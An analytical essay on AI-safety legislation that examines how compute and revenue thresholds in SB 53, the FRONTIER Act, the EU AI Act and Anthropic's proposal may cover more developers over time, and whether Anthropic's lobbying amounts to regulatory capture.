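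The FRONTIER Act reversed the trend in revenue thresholds. The federal draft that preceded it required a framework from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to a news report on ArcaMax. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the new bill has three coverage categories, up from two in the draft. For a company that spends heavily on AI, the revenue threshold for the framework requirement fell from $500 million a year to an average of about $17 million a year.

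Until the summer of 2026, most revisions moved the heaviest duties towards larger firms. Similarly, CSIS found that the strictest state bills up to June failed, while modest ones that followed existing industry practice became law. This is some evidence that legislators will not quickly extend the duties to small developers. But sponsors made most of these concessions to get a bill passed. Once a law is in force, they no longer need to win over its opponents, and the threshold stays the same unless the legislature changes it.

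### How a fixed compute threshold covers more models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how fast coverage could grow. The first model in its data to exceed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. If past trends continue, about 30 models will have exceeded that level by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. Epoch's scenarios range from 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030.

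To project how many models will exceed the threshold, Epoch first estimates the largest training run of each year from spending on hardware, computing performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below this maximum much as they have been since 2010. Finally, it draws a sample of models from that distribution and counts those above the threshold. In the middle scenario, the largest computing cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Epoch lowered its investment assumptions after finding that the original ones implied an unreasonable demand for electricity.

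The count covers only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many citations, and it treats several versions of one underlying model as a single model. It is therefore probably too low for a threshold far below the compute used by the leading models. At a threshold of 10^23 operations, Epoch knew of at least 324 models but considered only 156 of them notable. By 2030, models trained with 10^26 operations may be as ordinary as these. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the largest models that year will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025.

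Smaller firms could be among the newcomers because training costs are falling. In Epoch's middle scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year while spending on the largest cluster roughly triples. Each dollar of hardware therefore provides about 50% more training every year, partly because runs last longer. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations that costs $110 million today would cost about $20 million in four years, which many venture-backed companies could afford.

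Inflation has a much slower effect. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, a company whose $400 million in revenue grows only with inflation will pass California's $500 million threshold in about nine years. Growth in the AI market matters more. Anthropic's annualized revenue is already about 134 times the threshold. If that revenue doubles while the threshold stays the same, the smallest covered developer will be half as large relative to Anthropic as it is now, but will have the same duties.

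### Counting companies instead of models

An increase from 30 models to 235 would add fewer companies than models, because OpenAI and Google each release several models and each company counts once. Most developers would also have to meet a revenue test before the heaviest duties applied to them.

Epoch does not forecast the number of developers, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that by 2030 the average developer of models trained with more than 10^26 operations has released six of them, or two a year for three years, and that half of these developers have more than $500 million in revenue.

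| Epoch's scenario | Models above 10^26 operations by 2030 | Developers, at six models each | Developers that also pass the revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 61 | 10 | 5 |
| Middle | 235 | 39 | 20 |
| High | 528 | 88 | 44 |

The middle estimate is 20 companies, compared with the five to eight that Brookings believes SB 53 covers now. Both assumptions are guesses. If developers averaged three models each, the middle scenario would have 78 developers, but many of the extra ones would be small companies with a single model, so a smaller share would pass the revenue test. Between 10 and 40 large frontier developers seems plausible.

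Many of the newly covered firms would probably be large companies from other industries rather than start-ups. Neil Chilson counted about 9,100 American companies above the revenue threshold in California's SB 53. If one in 300 of them trained a frontier model once doing so cost $20 million, the law would cover about 30 more large frontier developers, mostly banks, retailers and manufacturers that could easily afford to comply.

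Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, since competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars. They disagree partly about what counts as a start-up. A five-year-old lab with $600 million in sales can afford $10 million in compliance costs, but it is also the kind of firm most likely to take customers from Anthropic.

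As the thresholds come to cover more developers, duties with no revenue test would affect smaller firms more than duties that have one. California would require all 39 developers in the middle scenario to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The FRONTIER Act would then cover more than the "handful of companies" Representative Franklin described.

The problem is greatest in Europe, which has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. A training run that reaches the European threshold costs about $11 million now and would cost about $2 million in four years. If the threshold stayed the same, a company with a few dozen employees could have the same duties as Google.

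### Efficiency and the case for a lower threshold

Better training methods create pressure in the opposite direction. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a developer gets from a given amount of compute. The Reason Foundation says it has often doubled every 16 months. If that continues, the number of operations needed to match a model trained with 10^26 today will be:

operations needed = 10^26 / 2^(months / 16)

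The table combines this formula with the fall in the cost of training described above.

| Years from now | Cost of a run of 10^26 operations | Operations needed to match today's 10^26 model | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $110 million | 10^26 | $110 million |
| 2 | $47 million | 3.5 × 10^25 | $17 million |
| 4 | $20 million | 1.25 × 10^25 | $2.5 million |

After four years, a legislature could raise or lower the threshold and say in either case that it was only keeping the law up to date. If it wants to cover only a few leading companies, it has good reason to raise the threshold, since a $20 million training run is no longer exceptional. It would have to lower the threshold to about 10^25 operations to cover every model as capable as today's.

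Rising efficiency explains part of the gap between Anthropic's compute threshold and California's. About 32 months passed between Biden's executive order and Anthropic's June 2026 proposal. At the Reason Foundation's rate, efficiency would have quadrupled in that time, which would justify lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25. Anthropic proposed going further, to 10^25. The rate is uncertain, though, and Anthropic may also have wanted to cover less capable models than the order did.

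A threshold that rose with the compute used to train the largest models would avoid most of the growth in coverage. A law could, for example, apply only to models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far. Epoch AI projects that about 11 notable models a year will meet that threshold by 2030, with 3 in its low scenario and 56 in its high one. The number of such models has grown by about 11% a year since 2010, far more slowly than the number above any fixed threshold.

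Such a law would protect small firms very well, but it would protect the public rather little because it would stop covering models that are still dangerous. If the largest run of 2025 used 3 × 10^26 operations and the largest of 2030 uses 1,000 times as many, the threshold in 2030 would be 3 × 10^28. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2030, but its developer would have no duties under the law.

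The EU's AI Act tries to combine a fixed threshold with a flexible definition. It presumes that a model trained with more than a set amount of compute has high-impact capabilities, but it defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal AI centre write a similarly flexible definition, based on dangerous capabilities. Small developers would then get less warning that the rules were about to cover them than they would under a compute threshold.

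### Who may change the thresholds

How far coverage drifts depends partly on who can correct it.

| Law or proposal | Who may change the thresholds | Allowed direction | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The legislature | Either | Yearly recommendations from a state department, starting by January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Either | When technology changes enough to require it |
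| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | At least every two years |
| Anthropic's framework | Not settled | Not settled | At least yearly, by a government agency |

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) urged legislators to plan for thresholds to change. They warned that efficiency gains might require very frequent updates to compute thresholds. They also recommended a way to replace compute as the measure, because changing the threshold does not help if compute stops being a good guide to risk.

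The July 2025 draft of California's bill would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" every year, after considering how easily companies could tell in advance whether they were covered. But the attorney general could not have added "less well-resourced developers", or developers far behind the frontier, unless the legislature passed a new law. If such developers seemed dangerous, the attorney general would have had to send the legislature a proposal for dealing with them.

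The September amendments removed the regulator's power to change the definitions. The Department of Technology now recommends changes, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. This protects small firms from a regulator suddenly extending the law to cover them. It also makes it harder to raise a threshold that has come to cover too many firms, because a busy legislature has to pass a bill. As computing gets cheaper, the law will cover more firms if the legislature leaves the threshold unchanged.

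The FRONTIER Act makes it even harder to extend coverage to smaller firms. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* highlights this one-way power.

The Under Secretary can raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which fits poorly with the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. If those advances let a developer build a dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 operations, the logical response would be to lower the threshold. Raising it could also free more firms than intended. A threshold of 10^27 would release a developer with a 3 × 10^26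 model from every duty in the bill, including incident reports, because the compute threshold defines even the lowest tier.

The European Commission has the most freedom to change which firms are covered. It can amend the compute threshold through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the member states can block. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend it. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a risky model below the threshold. A European start-up is therefore more likely than a Californian one to get timely relief from the rules, but it can be less sure that its exemption will last.

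Anthropic's framework would adjust its revenue threshold for inflation, but it specifies no such adjustment for the $1 billion spending threshold. Over time, inflation would lower the amount, in real terms, that a laboratory with no sales could spend before the rules covered it.

### When a later law removes the exemption

California's legislature has said that it may later regulate smaller developers. In the findings of SB 53, which Chilson quotes in Out of Control, it wrote that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The findings have no legal force of their own, but they show investors that the legislature regards the exemption as provisional.

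The cost table shows why that time could come soon. If a model trained with 10^26 operations is dangerous enough to regulate in 2026, and a company can build an equally capable one for $2.5 million in 2030, a developer's budget will be a poor indicator of how dangerous its model is. A serious incident involving a small company's model would make the exemption hard to defend.

Removing the exemption would hurt a start-up more than crossing a revenue threshold does, because the start-up would have to pay even if its product failed. At the $10 million yearly cost and 15% discount rate used earlier, a 30% chance of losing the exemption in four years is equivalent to paying about $11 million today. That is more than six times the figure for the earlier start-up that was unlikely to outgrow its exemption.

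Federal politics has made stricter rules more likely than when SB 53 passed. Hashim and colleagues call two proposals from late 2026 the strongest and most comprehensive so far. They report that Representative Obernolte, who led the July version of the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised bill. The revised bill may therefore drop provisions from the July version, perhaps including the ban on lowering thresholds. But stricter rules need not apply to more firms, and Hashim and colleagues describe no proposal to regulate every AI start-up.

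Another argument for keeping the exemption is that by the time a small company can build a model cheaply, many others can too, and someone may already have published a similar one for anyone to download. Requiring the small company to write a safety framework would then do little to keep the capability from people who want to misuse it. Spending on vaccines or computer security might do more to prevent harm.

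Legislators could also widen coverage without including small developers. Chilson predicts that if large companies start customising other developers' models instead of training their own, California will try to regulate those companies too. That would bring many more firms under the law, most of them bigger than the AI start-ups it exempts.

### Thresholds in tax, banking, auditing and merger law

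The American alternative minimum tax is the standard example of what can happen when a legal threshold is not regularly updated. It grew out of a 1969 law that Congress passed after the Treasury reported that 155 people with high incomes had paid no federal income tax. Congress did not tie the exemption to inflation, and by the early 2010s about four million taxpayers owed the tax. Roughly 30 million would have owed it for 2012 if Congress had not raised the exemption again. Congress indexed the exemption in January 2013, and the 2017 tax law raised it so far that only about 200,000 people still had to pay.

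Congress was slow to act partly because a permanent fix would have cost the government much of the revenue it expected. An AI safety law brings in only fees and fines, so legislators have less reason to resist raising its thresholds. But 20 AI developers would get less attention from legislators than millions of taxpayers do.

Lawmakers can leave a threshold unchanged even longer when few people know about it. Bommasani and colleagues mention a $500,000 revenue threshold in the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main American law on wages and hours. Congress set that figure in 1989 and has not changed it. Prices have more than doubled since then, so the threshold now covers businesses with less than half the real revenue it originally required.

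Bank regulation shows that thresholds can also rise sharply. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply some of the rules to banks with more than $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the looser approach after 2018 had made supervision less effective. The bank had other serious problems, including poor management of its interest-rate risk, but its failure suggests that raising a threshold to relieve mid-sized firms can leave a dangerous one with too little oversight.

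Congress spent years postponing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's auditor checks for small companies, then permanently exempted those companies in 2010. A start-up that had expected the postponements to end would have prepared for a requirement that never took effect for firms its size. SB 53's exemption could also last, despite the legislature's warning.

Merger law has the most orderly system for updating a threshold. Companies must notify the American government before completing deals above a certain value. In 2000, Congress raised the basic threshold from $15 million to $50 million and required it to be adjusted each year from 2005 in line with the size of the economy. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million without another vote in Congress. Consumer prices rose by about 70% over roughly the same period, so the threshold went up in real terms.

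The choice of index would matter even more in AI, because the industry is growing much faster than prices. Over four years, 2.5% inflation would raise a $500 million revenue threshold to about $550 million. If the threshold followed the industry's total revenue and that grew tenfold, it would reach $5 billion. With the inflation index, the rules would cover more firms as the market expanded. The industry index would keep the number closer to today's, but a developer with $4 billion in sales would have only the lighter duties.

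## What companies' lobbying reveals about who gains

Anthropic has repeatedly asked governments to regulate companies like itself. Many critics treat this as evidence that the rules would hold back its competitors, because they reason that a business wouldn't ask for rules unless it expected to profit from them. If that inference is sound, companies' lobbying already reflects their own estimates of who gains, and nobody else needs to estimate compliance costs or count the firms above a threshold.

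### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known version of the suspicion that companies support regulation because it hurts their competitors. His example, published in 1983, was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Yandle argued that regulation tends to last when it has both kinds of supporter. In the AI version of this argument, safety researchers are the Baptists and Anthropic is the bootlegger.

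To get from a developer's support for a rule to a competitive moat, a critic needs three premises:

- the company asks only for rules that it expects to raise its profits;
- its forecast is correct;
- a rule can raise its profits only by weakening smaller rivals.

Yandle's theory makes the profit motive plausible but offers little support for the other two premises. Companies misjudge regulation fairly often, and a rule can benefit a large developer without harming a start-up.

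The bootlegger analogy also fits a size-limited law badly. The Sunday laws restricted legal sellers of alcohol, and bootleggers gained because they kept selling. A law that restricts Google and exempts a start-up puts the start-up in the bootlegger's position, so by this reasoning start-ups should lobby for SB 53 and Google should fight it. A critic who thinks the incumbents are the bootleggers first has to show that the exemption fails in practice, for instance because customers demand the same documents from exempt companies too.

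### Other reasons to ask for rules

Anthropic's executives may believe what they say about the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and says that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom. A company that slows down alone loses customers to companies that don't, so even a sincere executive has a reason to want a law that binds competitors. But those competitors are the other leading developers, so a rule covering five companies would meet the concern without applying to start-ups.

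Supporting a law also costs a developer little if it already does what the law requires, as Anthropic said it did with SB 53. The law may still raise costs for a large rival that does less testing. That would shift business among the incumbents rather than keep newcomers out.

Many companies want federal preemption, meaning one federal rule that replaces many state rules. Suppose 20 states each add $1 million a year to a covered developer's costs. That $20 million is about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue and 3.3% of the revenue of a developer with $600 million in revenue. A federal law that replaced all 20 states' rules would help the smaller developer more relative to its revenue, even if the larger one had paid for the lobbying.

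Finally, a company that expects some law to pass will compare a bill with the likely alternative, not with having no law. If it sees a 20% chance of a licensing regime that would cost it $100 million a year, its expected cost is $20 million a year. It would therefore support a transparency law that cost it $10 million a year and removed that chance, even though it would still be worse off than before anyone proposed regulation.

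### The dispute between David Sacks and Anthropic

Axios' *New AI battle* reports that the White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that 50 sets of rules would slow innovation. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and, after it failed, endorsed SB 53. This counts against the theory that Anthropic mainly wanted relief from state rules, since the moratorium would have provided that relief without requiring anything of the company in return.

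In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder and policy head Jack Clark published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Clark called the accusation perplexing.

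Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered about a week later that Anthropic had supported SB 53's revenue exemption and proposed an early version of it. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is the better answer, because Anthropic could value start-ups that buy access to Claude while wanting fewer that train competing models.

Both sides of the dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration had financial interests. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm Greylock had invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Axios noted that Sacks and other White House AI advisers also came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's view because the company stands to gain would have to discount the advisers'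 views too.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework put the exemption into a federal proposal, but in August Sacks repeated the charge on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the computing needed to train and run models. Kahn (2026) reports both remarks in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

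The nickname refers to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks predicted long queues for testing and approving models, while China adopted no such constraints. That is a reasonable objection to a licensing law, but it applies much less to SB 53, under which developers publish their documents and don't have to wait for approval.

Kahn defended Amodei with the example of restaurants. Large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This shows that competition can survive regulation, but the example understates the risk to competition in AI. Diners would hardly notice if a rule deterred ten restaurants, whereas deterring one frontier laboratory could remove a tenth or more of the field.

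### Slowing down while in the lead

In September 2026 Amodei went further and asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably. Karpf agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In October the columnist Doescher (2026) argued more bluntly, in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly". That would give Anthropic a motive to seek protection from competition, but a particular rule may not provide it.

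Whether a speed limit would protect the leader depends on who has to obey it. Suppose a challenger is six months behind and both companies progress at the same rate. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the challenger needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's present position. If the rule slows only the leader, the challenger gains half a month every month and catches up after a year. Exempting the challenger would therefore put the leader at a serious disadvantage instead of protecting it, at least until the challenger grew large enough to be covered too.

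In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) named five principles for legislation at the end of November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems without people), and a slower pace at the frontier. He also acknowledged that leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the field.

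Sacks responded on 30 November by repeating his objection to the 10^25 compute threshold. By then he and Amodei disagreed less about the principle than about which companies the rules would cover. In the October post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced, Sacks had already accepted that some of the ideas might suit true frontier companies, and Amodei maintained that his proposals applied only to those companies.

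### A draft that protected its author

Safety advocates had a nearly opposite complaint about the draft bill that leaked in October 2026. They thought it protected Anthropic from the government.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would need to petition a federal court to block a dangerous model. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe that meets the same casualty or damage threshold as California's law. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

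Under the draft, the court would decide without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators. It would have to weigh how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. It would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

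Anthropic had recent reasons to fear sudden government action. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February, and in June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to its Fable 5 model. Anthropic's revenue is about $184 million a day at its current rate, so a week-long halt to all sales would cost it nearly $1.3 billion. A law that lowered the yearly chance of such a halt by one percentage point would be worth about $13 million in expected sales, more than the $10 million compliance cost used in earlier examples.

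That gain does not depend on burdening start-ups. If the court procedure protected developers of every size, a small company with one product might value it even more than Anthropic does, because a month without sales could bankrupt it. The protection would give incumbents a competitive advantage only if they had it and challengers did not. The public would be worse off, because dangerous models would stay on the market longer.

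The draft's treatment of evaluators also fits poorly with a plan to keep rivals out. It would let evaluators certify themselves, with no licence or federal standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. That would be bad for safety, but it would also make compliance cheaper for a firm that had just crossed the threshold. Licensed evaluators, as in the FRONTIER Act, would probably cost more and be harder to hire.

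In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft's aim but not all of its wording. He compared the blocking procedure to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and said the standard of proof should not be impossible for the government to meet. On state laws, he said Anthropic had argued since 2024 that Congress should override them only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the text so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

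Cimino also gave a tactical reason for overriding state laws, saying that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a safety bill that doesn't constrain regulation somewhere. So the clause could be a concession to get votes, a benefit Anthropic wanted for itself, or both. Mowshowitz was unpersuaded. He thought the proposed federal standard was far from strong, and that the risk of permanently losing control over AI calls for officials to block a model first and argue afterwards. He accepted that officials could abuse this power, but concluded that Anthropic appeared to be putting its business interests first.

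### Where companies stood on the bills

If size-limited rules protect incumbents, as the moat theory holds, the largest developers should support them and small ones should oppose them. The table compares positions on California's two bills.

| Organisation | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse |
| Meta | Opposed | Did not endorse; called the signed law a positive step |
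| OpenAI | Opposed; preferred federal rules | Did not endorse; asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in start-ups | Opposed | Criticised the signed law but praised its provisions for start-ups |

Support for SB 1047 did not rise with company size. Three of the four large developers opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz and more than 100 start-ups that signed a letter organised by Y Combinator, which funds and trains new firms. Anthropic, the most favourable to the bill of the four, was also the smallest, with far less revenue than OpenAI and a tiny fraction of Google's. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then barely a year old, supported the bill.

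Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed a far weaker bill. Anthropic asked for major changes to SB 1047 in its first letter, from July 2024, which can fairly be read as opposition. After the legislature made some of them, Anthropic leaned towards the bill in a second letter that August. Its requests included limiting the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred, and dropping a proposed new agency. Both changes would have reduced the burden on every covered developer, including any small one.

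The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the opposite case in *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), while the legislature was still debating SB 1047. It argued that reporting duties would fall on developers with "meager resources" and that a new state agency could demand compliance from companies of any size. But by then the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few such developers could afford. The essay also attributed many state AI bills to the "hidden hand of Big Tech," but Google and Meta were lobbying to defeat SB 1047.

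Heritage had a stronger argument about open models. It praised Meta's Llama as a tool that lets small companies compete, and many start-ups feared that SB 1047 would make Meta stop releasing such models. This fear helps explain why companies that the bill exempted fought it so hard. They could lose access to free models even if the exemption worked exactly as written.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Clark criticised the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, partly because he thought its fines could endanger smaller companies. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to them. The governor then negotiated a text much closer to California's, and Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the law when she signed it that December. Meanwhile, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were helping to fund Leading the Future, a political group with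 more than $100 million that campaigned against Bores. Brockman was therefore spending heavily to defeat the author of a law that is said to protect large developers such as OpenAI.

The federal FRONTIER Act offers another test, because Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill to Congress after Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced theirs. Anthropic's draft has a higher revenue threshold and would exempt some well-funded start-ups with modest sales that the Act's large tier would cover. If Anthropic had wanted to burden small challengers, it could have supported the Act instead. However, Anthropic's spending test would cover some laboratories with no sales that the Act would treat lightly, so its draft isn't more lenient in every case.

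Companies' positions varied more with how burdensome the duties were than with company size. Large developers fought SB 1047, which would have exposed them to lawsuits, and objected less to later bills that mainly required documents. Companies would behave this way if they disliked burdensome rules, tolerated lighter ones and feared stricter ones.

### How much weight an endorsement can bear

Anthropic's support for a law should change few minds about whether the law protects incumbents. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it does. She thinks a large developer would support a law that protects incumbents 80% of the time, but would also support a harmless one 50% of the time, for reasons like those above. One endorsement should then raise her estimate from 50% to about 62%. If she thought developers supported harmless laws only 10% of the time, her estimate would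 rise to 89%. Most of the disagreement about Anthropic's motives is about how often developers would support harmless laws.

She should also count the opponents. With the same figures, Anthropic's support and the opposition of Google, Meta and OpenAI would together lower her estimate to about 9%. That is too low, because the companies share trade associations and did not decide independently, but her estimate should still fall. Critics who cite only Anthropic's support leave out the other three companies' opposition.

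A company's opposition to a law doesn't prove that the law promotes competition. An incumbent may lobby against a uniform rule that cuts its profit, even if the rule would keep a weak entrant out of the market. France's rules for firms with at least 50 employees likewise cost large firms money while protecting them from some rivals. Managers who dislike inspectors may also fight a law that would help their company.

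### What the share price can show

Investors have money at stake, so their reaction to a law might be more reliable than a lobbyist's letter. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its shares jumped on the day Amodei shared his second essay (Nitzberg, 2026, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*), closing up 15.86% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*). A critic could take this as a sign that investors expect Anthropic to profit from regulation.

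The essay is a poor explanation for the rise. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index gained 1.45% that day, which leaves about 14 percentage points to explain. When an event makes an outcome more likely, the share price moves by roughly the increase in probability multiplied by the outcome's effect on the company's value. If the essay made federal legislation five percentage points more likely, the legislation would have to be worth nearly three times Anthropic's value to produce a 14% gain.

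Other causes are more plausible. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reported that the shares had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the essay. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) noted that an analyst at the investment bank Baird began covering the company that week and recommended buying the stock. EconoTimes also reported that the brokerage Wedbush expected the essay to have little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs. The shares had only six earlier days of trading, too few to establish how large a normal daily movement was.

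Even a clear share-price reaction to an actual law would be hard to interpret. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares when Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Google's parent did, but it is worth trillions of dollars, so the effect of a $10 million yearly cost would be too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in its share price. An incumbent could also gain because it avoided a harsher law. The value of exempt challengers would be a more useful measure, since it should fall if the law protects incumbents and rise if the exemption works. But most challengers are private, and their valuations change only when they raise money, so researchers would have to compare funding rounds over several years.

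### Reading the amendments

A company's request to change one clause is better evidence of what it wants than an endorsement, which covers dozens of clauses, including some the company may dislike. Anthropic asked for an exemption based on revenue and later proposed a more generous one, which favours smaller developers, although its low compute threshold works against them. Anthropic also demanded that the government go to court before blocking a model, which favours Anthropic directly.

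The companies' lobbying is better evidence that they acted in their own interest than that they tried to suppress start-ups. Evidence of suppression would be a private request to lower the $500 million threshold, to count the computing used to train a downloaded model against the small company that adapts it, or to make exempt developers hire the same auditors as Google.
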